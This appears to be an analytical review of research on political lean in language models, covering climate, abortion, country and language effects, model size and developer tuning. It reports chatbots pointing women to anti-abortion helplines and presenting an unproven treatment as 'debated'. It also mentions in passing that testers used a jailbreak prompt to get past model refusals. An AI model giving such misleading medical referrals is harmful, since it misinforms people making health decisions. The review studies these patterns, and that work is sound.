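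This is better evidence of framing than of stance. The term "nuclear energy" could be missing because a model's text opposes new plants, mentions them only briefly or uses "nuclear power" instead. Returning to climate change under unrelated headings suggests that the models prioritize it, though climate change affects farming and so is an obvious thing to mention there.

A commenter on the article offers another explanation for the left-leaning proposals. The commenter argues that people on the left write more policy recommendations, so a model asked to write some imitates them. If so, the same model might look less left-wing when asked to assess a policy than when asked to propose one.

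Rozado got similar results for the United States in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), and recommends that AI systems prioritise factual accuracy and stay neutral on "most lawful normative issues", meaning questions of value. By this standard, a model should state plainly that nuclear plants emit little carbon but take no position on whether a country should build them.

Other people might find the same models too cautious. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports on a study of four chatbots' answers on nine environmental issues. The chatbots consistently proposed incremental changes and put responsibility on governments more than on businesses or investors. A conservative could see those answers as left-leaning because they call for government action, while a climate activist could see them as a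 defence of the status quo.

One small study found the reverse of the usual pattern. In *Cognitive Filter Bubble* (2025), Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues gave three freely available models short texts for or against abortion, nuclear energy and three other subjects, and asked what they thought. All three mostly supported abortion. Mixtral 8x7B gave a favourable or neutral answer to 28 of the 50 texts against abortion, and Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each did so for 39. Given a text arguing that a ban would save "innocent babies", Mixtral replied that a ban could lead to unsafe abortions and infringe on "reproductive rights".

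On nuclear energy, Llama's responses were mostly supportive, Mixtral's were between support and balance, and Gemma's were between opposition and balance. Gemma's responses usually matched the stance of the text it had been given.

The labels are rough, because the stance classifier correctly identified the side of only 75% of the original abortion texts. Counting neutral answers as favourable may also make the models look firmer than they were. But all three models leaned the same way on abortion, while they differed on nuclear energy. A tester who used nuclear energy to represent climate change would therefore have concluded that models are more divided on climate than on abortion.

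### Medical accuracy and referrals on abortion

Recent studies of language models' answers about abortion mostly check medical facts and referrals, and some have found false balance that favours abortion's opponents. In a medication abortion, a woman takes mifepristone, which blocks the hormone progesterone, and then misoprostol, which makes the uterus expel the pregnancy. Some anti-abortion groups promote "abortion pill reversal", which means taking progesterone after mifepristone. A 2023 review of mostly poor-quality studies found that pregnancies were not significantly more likely to continue when women took progesterone after mifepristone than when they took mifepristone alone.

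In August 2025, the US watchdog Campaign for Accountability asked ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity, Meta AI and Google's AI Mode two questions: "Can I reverse the effects of an abortion pill?" and "Can I change my mind after taking mifepristone?" *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025) reports that seven of the ten answers gave the number of a helpline run by Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organisation. Perplexity and Meta AI called the safety and effectiveness of the reversal treatment "debated", although medical bodies agree that it is unproven. Only one answer mentioned that many pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone.

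Ten answers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the wording of the questions doesn't fully explain them. Promoters of the treatment use the word "reverse", but ChatGPT and Perplexity also gave the helpline when asked about changing one's mind.

Campaign for Accountability suspects the cause is that more text promotes abortion pill reversal than rebuts it. It estimates that more than 500 crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, promote reversal on their websites, while only a few medical organisations have published rebuttals. The newsletter article *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* quotes a similar explanation from the news site openDemocracy, that medical institutions have less incentive to make their pages easy for algorithms to find. This could affect both a chatbot's training text and the search results it uses when answering.

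A team of journalists tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in 36 conversations between February and April 2026, posing as three women with unwanted pregnancies. Chernobylskaya (2026) reports in *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* that the first answers were sympathetic and mostly accurate, and that most explained the options, including abortion. But in 11 of the 12 German conversations, the chatbots listed the Catholic charity Caritas alongside other counselling services. More than 20 years ago, Caritas stopped issuing the certificate that women need for an abortion under Germany's counselling rules. Dotto (2026) reports in *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación* that in another of the team's conversations, ChatGPT combined information from clinics, campaigners and an anti-abortion service as if all were equally reliable.

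Opponents of abortion make the opposite complaint. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, asked four chatbots "What is a crisis pregnancy center?" and found that three recommended Planned Parenthood, a large US abortion provider, or used it as a source. In *ChatGPT is Aiding Abortion Vendors* (2026), Students for Life objects that chatbots link to "pro-abortion organizations" and wants them to tell users about free pregnancy centres instead.

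Both complaints could be accurate. A question about reversing the abortion pill leads to pages by the treatment's promoters, and a question about crisis pregnancy centres leads to pages by their critics. If chatbots rely on whichever side has written most about the exact question, their referrals will favour different sides on different questions. These referrals don't show what a model would write about abortion law.

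Older studies also found medical errors. Salon (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which healthcare providers and researchers judged only 65% of GPT-3.5's answers about abortion "acceptable". *Can an LLM tell me if I can…* summarises earlier studies which found that models tended to overstate the risks. An exaggerated risk can discourage a woman from having an abortion even if the model takes no position on whether it should be legal.

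### Training on facts

If models support climate action mainly because they have learned the facts, training a model to prefer true statements should make it more supportive of climate action. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) offers some evidence on this. Researchers at MIT trained 12 reward models on true and false statements, using three sizes of the Pythia model and four collections of facts. They first removed the political examples they had found, including 35 about climate change in a set of science questions. They then took 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements and compared the scores each statement received from these models and from three existing reward models trained on human ratings.

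The truth-trained models usually scored the left-leaning statements higher, but the results by topic are less well known. Negative numbers in the table mean higher scores for left-leaning statements. Each topic's figure is added to the baseline, and an asterisk marks figures that are statistically distinguishable from zero:

| | Trained on human ratings | Trained on facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline lean | −0.516* | −0.050* |
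| Climate change | −0.855* | −0.016 |
| Renewable energy | −0.344* | −0.061* |
| Labour unions | −0.153 | −0.182* |
| Death penalty | +0.033 | +0.201* |
| Taxation | +0.641* | +0.081* |

The two columns use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. The models trained on human ratings leaned especially far left on climate change, with a total of −1.371. The truth-trained models had a total of −0.066, hardly different from their baseline. They leaned furthest left on labour unions, where there is no scientific consensus on which side is right. Abortion is not among the listed topics.

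These results count against the idea that a general preference for truth produces the lean on climate. They suggest that human ratings, or the other text that shaped those models, are a more likely cause. But because the researchers removed the climate examples, the experiment can't show what happens when a model learns climate science. And GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs of statements to express political opinions, so they don't separate the cause of warming from what to do about it.

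The researchers also checked whether the style of the training data could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words such as "not", for example, a model might score both lower. A very simple model that used only three-word sequences showed a similar lean on only one of the four collections. Most of the truth-trained models' lean therefore remained unexplained.

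### Comparing the explanations

The wording of the test is the explanation with the strongest evidence. When researchers gave the same model more realistic requests, its lean towards climate urgency shrank. But wording doesn't fully explain the lean, because GPT 5.4 mini still leaned towards urgency on these requests when users asked for information or an opinion, while its answers on immigration and AI were almost exactly balanced.

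Expert consensus could well explain that remaining lean. A model that states the consensus on warming will sound more urgent than one that treats it as an open question, even if it recommends no policy. The division over nuclear energy also fits this explanation, since scientific agreement about warming doesn't settle which power plants a country should build.

Training text could explain why the models' answers on abortion seem to favour different sides on different questions. It can't easily explain why Grok's answers on climate changed between versions while its competitors' answers did not. Evidently, a developer can override the pattern in the text through training or the system prompt.

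Developers might also train models to be especially careful about abortion, but if they do, the models still rarely refuse to answer. All ten of Campaign for Accountability's questions got an answer, and the chatbots the journalists tested generally explained the options straight away. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some American women fear chatbots will censor abortion information in certain states, and adds that it is unclear how companies' rules on illegal activities apply where abortion is a crime. These worries are reasonable, but they don't show that chatbots refuse to answer.

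Caution might instead lead models to write balanced texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote balanced texts about "the ethics of abortion", but on "the ethics of the death penalty", the largest models from six families wrote far more texts against the death penalty than for it. Both are moral questions that experts can't settle, and the prompts have the same form. The difference between factual and moral questions therefore can't fully explain the balance on abortion, and something about abortion in particular must make a difference.

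Comparing base models with their tuned versions on these two prompts would help identify the cause of the difference. If the base models already wrote balanced texts about abortion and one-sided texts about the death penalty, the cause would more likely be the training text. If the difference appeared only after tuning, the cause would more likely be human ratings or the developers' own rules.

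## How far model families differ

In the headline study, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 got different stance labels on three of ten issues. Röttger and colleagues, however, found that models from the same family took near-identical stances on the 212 issues in IssueBench, and that even models from competing companies differed little. Much of this conflict comes from how the two teams measured differences between models.

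### How IssueBench measures similarity

For each issue, Röttger and colleagues recorded the share of a model's responses that had each label, from "only pro" to refusal. They then compared every pair of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two models have identical shares and 1 when they have no label in common:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' shares for label i, and mᵢ is the average of the two. Suppose 60% of one model's essays on a carbon tax are "mostly pro" and 40% are neutral, while a second model has the reverse. Both averages are 50%, so the first sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or 0.029. The second sum is the same, so the divergence is also 0.029. Other invented pairs give these results:

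| "Mostly pro" texts, model 1 | "Mostly pro" texts, model 2 | JSD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 48% | 0.001 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.007 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.029 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

Averaged over all the issues, the divergence was below 0.01 for models from the same family and below 0.03 for every other pair. The researchers call even the second figure "an extremely high degree of similarity". That is a little generous, because 0.03 can mean a gap of 20 percentage points on a typical issue, enough to change which label is most common. Within families, the divergence was usually about 0.003, which allows a gap of about six points. Using a quarter of the templates changed a model's own results by about 0.001, so the differences within families are probably real but tiny.

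An average can also hide a few large disagreements. Two models that took opposite sides on six issues and wrote identically about the other 206 would have an average divergence of only 0.028.

The widest gaps in IssueBench were on two issues in Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, both developed by Chinese companies, often wrote neutral texts about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly critical. The two Chinese models also often wrote favourably about China's political system and almost never against it.

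Across all issues, however, the two models that differed most from each other were DeepSeek-V3 and a mid-sized Qwen model, even though both come from the same country. DeepSeek differed most from the other models overall, followed by Grok-3-mini. The team tested these two later than the rest and with randomness turned off, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why the headline study found larger differences

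Bang and colleagues labelled each model by whichever side its headlines resembled more, even if the gap was very small. In the first row of the table above, the two models would get different majority labels despite a divergence of 0.001. Majority labels also differed in IssueBench, where the smaller Llama 3.1 model had a neutral majority on 55 issues and the larger one on 62, although their overall divergence was below 0.01.

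Sampling noise may have added to the differences between model families. The models wrote their headlines ten at a time, and headlines from the same response are probably similar. A thousand of them would then contain less information than a thousand independent headlines, and a significance test that ignored this would too often indicate a stance where there is none.

Neither explanation accounts for the largest gap, on same-sex marriage, where the two Llama 2 models scored 23 and 3.3. But that score also rises when a model writes about legalisation more often, whereas IssueBench's classifier labels only the stance. IssueBench's average also includes crimes such as domestic violence, on which nearly all models agree. The studies tested different generations of Llama, so the newer pair may be more alike than the older pair. Running both methods on the same models would show how much of the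 conflict between the results comes from the measures.

### Country and language

To study the Chinese pattern more closely, Lim and Röttger collected 13,374 articles from US news about China and Chinese news about the United States. They chose 30 issues from each group and had four models write about all 60 in English and Chinese. The table shows the share of responses in favour minus the share against, in percentage points:

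| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

In English, all four models were more often critical than favourable on the China issues, and they differed by only 14 points. Switching to Chinese shifted Qwen's stance by 42 points. GPT-4o-mini wrote more favourably in Chinese than either Chinese model did in English, so a user's language can affect a model's stance more than which company made it.

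Lim and Röttger also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the effects of language and model origin. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between the US and Chinese models. Language mattered more on many of the China issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while model origin mattered more on most of the US issues. Both averages are well above IssueBench's 0.03, probably because their issues come from news about US–China relations, where the models differ most.

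The paper concludes that English prompts favour the United States, but the table doesn't clearly support this. The two American models were more favourable on US issues in Chinese than in English. However, a favourable text on a "US issue" doesn't always favour the United States. One of these issues is cooperation between China and Russia against the US, which was among the issues where GPT-4o-mini's responses differed most between languages.

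Having only two models from each country also makes it hard to separate a country's influence from a company's. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini was closer to DeepSeek than to Llama on the China issues. Lim and Röttger treat their results on origin as descriptive because they could not control the models' training data.

More direct questions produced a sharper split. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes and human rights. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about China according to the paper's results table, but on four according to its text. The other eight models all took the opposite side on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. OpenAI's four models all agreed on 22 of the 24 issues, which fits IssueBench's finding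 that families are alike.

The team then tried to change each stance by adding an opposing argument, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the question or translating it. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55%), the stance stayed the same in every test the team could run. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues, while Mistral 7B changed on 19, even though it had fewer tests because it could not answer the translated questions.

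On the seven issues involving countries that speak different languages, the models reversed their stance between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a prompt in Turkish makes a model draw more on Turkish texts, which more often support the Turkish position. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the training data.

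Models can also differ in whether they answer. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that Chinese models refused more of its 145 political questions than models from elsewhere, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so general differences in technology can't fully explain it. Lim and Röttger's writing tasks produced far fewer refusals. When prompted in Chinese, Qwen refused 5.3% of requests about China and DeepSeek refused 3.7%, compared with less than 2% for the American models.

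There is much less evidence that a model's country of origin affects its stance on other countries' domestic politics. Exler and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1 respond to the Wahl-O-Mat's statements on German politics and found a difference of only 1.8 points on a left–right scale. The researchers treat S1 as American, but its developers made it by further training a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so this pair is a poor test of origin.

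Language seems to matter less on general political questions, too. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight models in 14 languages and found that changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Older models may have been less stable. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports that the GPT models generally scored as libertarian left in English, but that GPT-3.5 scored as more authoritarian and right-wing in Urdu. Models from one family that score alike in English may therefore differ more in other languages.

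### Size

Exler and colleagues placed each model on a left–right scale by giving five German parties evenly spaced positions, from −1 for The Left to 1 for the AfD, in the order they sit in parliament. They converted each model's matches with the parties into a division of parliamentary seats, then averaged the positions of those seats. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 9% of the way from the centre to the left end, those with 32 billion were 14% of the way, and the two with 70 billion were 22% of the way.

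A small model can score near the centre without being politically moderate, because answers that are random or mostly "neutral" will match left-wing and right-wing parties about equally well.

Debevc and colleagues checked for this problem in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They counted how often a model's most likely answer pointed left on economic propositions and in the libertarian direction on social ones. Reversing the order of the options and their letters ensured that a model that ignored the propositions would score 0.50:

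| Model | Economic propositions | Social propositions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The smallest Gemma model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic propositions, but these answers cancelled out, so it had no detectable lean. The lean grew steadily with model size in both families, which could mean that larger models are further left or that their answers depend more on what the propositions say.

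Free-text results support the second explanation, because model size made much less difference there. Faulborn and colleagues found that model size had little effect on the lean of open models tuned to follow instructions. In IssueBench, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model had a majority label on 171 issues, 12 more than the 7-billion-parameter model, but eight of the 12 additional labels were neutral. The larger model was therefore more consistent but hardly more one-sided.

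This explanation works less well for the difference between the 32-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models that Exler and colleagues tested, since a 32-billion-parameter model can easily handle a yes-or-no question. But the models also differ in family, as the smaller ones are DeepSeek R1 and S1 and the larger ones are two Llama models.

Size had a clearer effect on whether models wrote what users asked for. When the prompt called an issue bad, the smallest Qwen model consistently wrote against it for 128 of IssueBench's 212 issues, and the largest did so for 152. Llama was an exception, as its smaller model did so for 167 issues and its larger model for 163.

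### What developers set out to build

Elon Musk has publicly objected to Grok's answers and promised to fix them, so Grok is a useful test of whether a company can move its model away from the others. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested Grok 4.1 and seven other models in 20 role-play scenarios on topics such as the minimum wage and police cameras. Each scenario has four stages that put growing pressure on the model to take a side. In the third, for example, a deadline approaches and the model must name its "non-negotiables".

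Three judge models scored the responses for ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition. The weighted sum of these scores runs from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

However, the judges gave a balanced sample response an average score of 15.5, so the centre of this scale is slightly above zero. Measured from 15.5, Claude's score of 25 is a mild lean to the left, and Grok is further to the right than it appears when measured from zero.

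The traits also mix political values with tone. "Moral certainty" counts as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal, so a demand for higher taxes on the rich could score as less liberal because it is blunt. In the paper's breakdown by trait, which covers a slightly different set of responses, Claude scores 28 and Grok −18. These two traits account for almost a third of that gap. Without them, Claude would still score 21 and Grok −10, so tone does not explain the whole gap.

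One scenario asked about a carbon tax to fund green energy. GPT supported the tax, Claude and both Qwen models supported it with conditions, Llama moved towards support, and Gemini was mixed. Grok and DeepSeek opposed it, even though DeepSeek had the second most liberal score overall. A model's average score is therefore a poor guide to its stance on a single issue, although one role-play scenario is weak evidence of how a model would write about carbon taxes elsewhere.

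Grok also differed from its competitors in other tests, but those tests did not show it to be generally conservative. In the Swedish study, it differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender, but was still marginally closest to the Social Democrats. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with the Political Compass Test and a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. Grok's Political Compass result had moved clearly to the right since an earlier test, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The researchers see this as a sign that it is hard to change a model's politics by adjusting specific answers.

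The Brookings test also included two chatbots from conservative social media companies. Gab's Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both questionnaires, and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But its answer changed between repetitions on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". In the Washington Post's test the following June, half of Arya's short answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or Arya's training may have affected its multiple-choice answers more than its free text.

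Truth Search, from Donald Trump's company Truth Social, scored on the left in both questionnaires. It runs on the AI search engine Perplexity, and the only obvious adjustment was to its sources. It repeatedly cited the same few conservative outlets, even when the articles had little to do with the question. So a developer can change what a chatbot cites without making its answers conservative.

### Whether newer models are more neutral

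The evidence on whether models' political leans vary with release date is mixed. Exler and colleagues found Llama 3 models about three points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. *Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that leans had changed with release date. That paper was the first version of Peng and colleagues' study of 43 models, but the revised version found no consistent relationship between release date and lean.

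A fair comparison over time needs the same questions in the same words. Brookings came close to this by reusing the prompts from David Rozado's 2024 analysis, and found that the mainstream chatbots that answered, apart from Grok, were still on the left. Alali and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than a year apart, took the same side on all 24 issues.

Anthropic's models did change in how willing they were to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 usually picked an option and added context about the debate. Sonnet 4.5 often refused even after the researchers had repeated the instruction several times, and sometimes described its choice as arbitrary. Gemini consistently refused. Refusals like these leave a model without a position on a left–right scale, which is different from a position at the centre, and they don't show what the model would write in an essay.

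The most recent results differ more by company than by date. In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Gemini gave both sides on nearly every question, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave only one. Newer models may be more cautious about multiple-choice questions on politics, but there is no good evidence that models in general are becoming more balanced.

### Why rankings change from test to test

Most model families are close together, so a small change in method can reorder them. In PoliticsBench, Claude is the least liberal of the seven left-leaning models in the table of overall scores, with 25, but the most liberal of them in the breakdown by trait, with 28. Grok comes last in both tables, so its distance from the others is a much safer finding than their order.

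The task can change which side a model appears to be on. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarise sets of news articles with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. Between 50% and 56% of the Llama 3 models' summaries leaned right, while 44% to 54% of the smaller Qwen 2.5 models' summaries leaned left. On the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire, however, the large Llama models were the furthest left. Models have to pick positions on a questionnaire, whereas the lean of a summary depends on which details they keep from the articles.

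How much model families appear to differ also depends on the issues tested. DeepSeek looks much like its competitors on a test that covers mostly American domestic policy, but very different on one where a fifth of the questions are about China, as in Alali and colleagues' study.

A ranking also depends on how the tester handles refusals. Yang and colleagues first asked each question normally, then used a jailbreak prompt if the model gave no valid answer. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 49% of the normal prompts and GPT-4o-mini answered 87%, so about half of Llama's final answers came from the jailbreak, compared with a ninth of GPT-4o-mini's. The final scores for all 43 models were very similar to those from the normal prompts alone, so the jailbreak probably didn't distort the overall results much. Still, a tester who left out refusals would be ranking Llama on half as many answers, and one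 who counted them as neutral would move it towards the centre.
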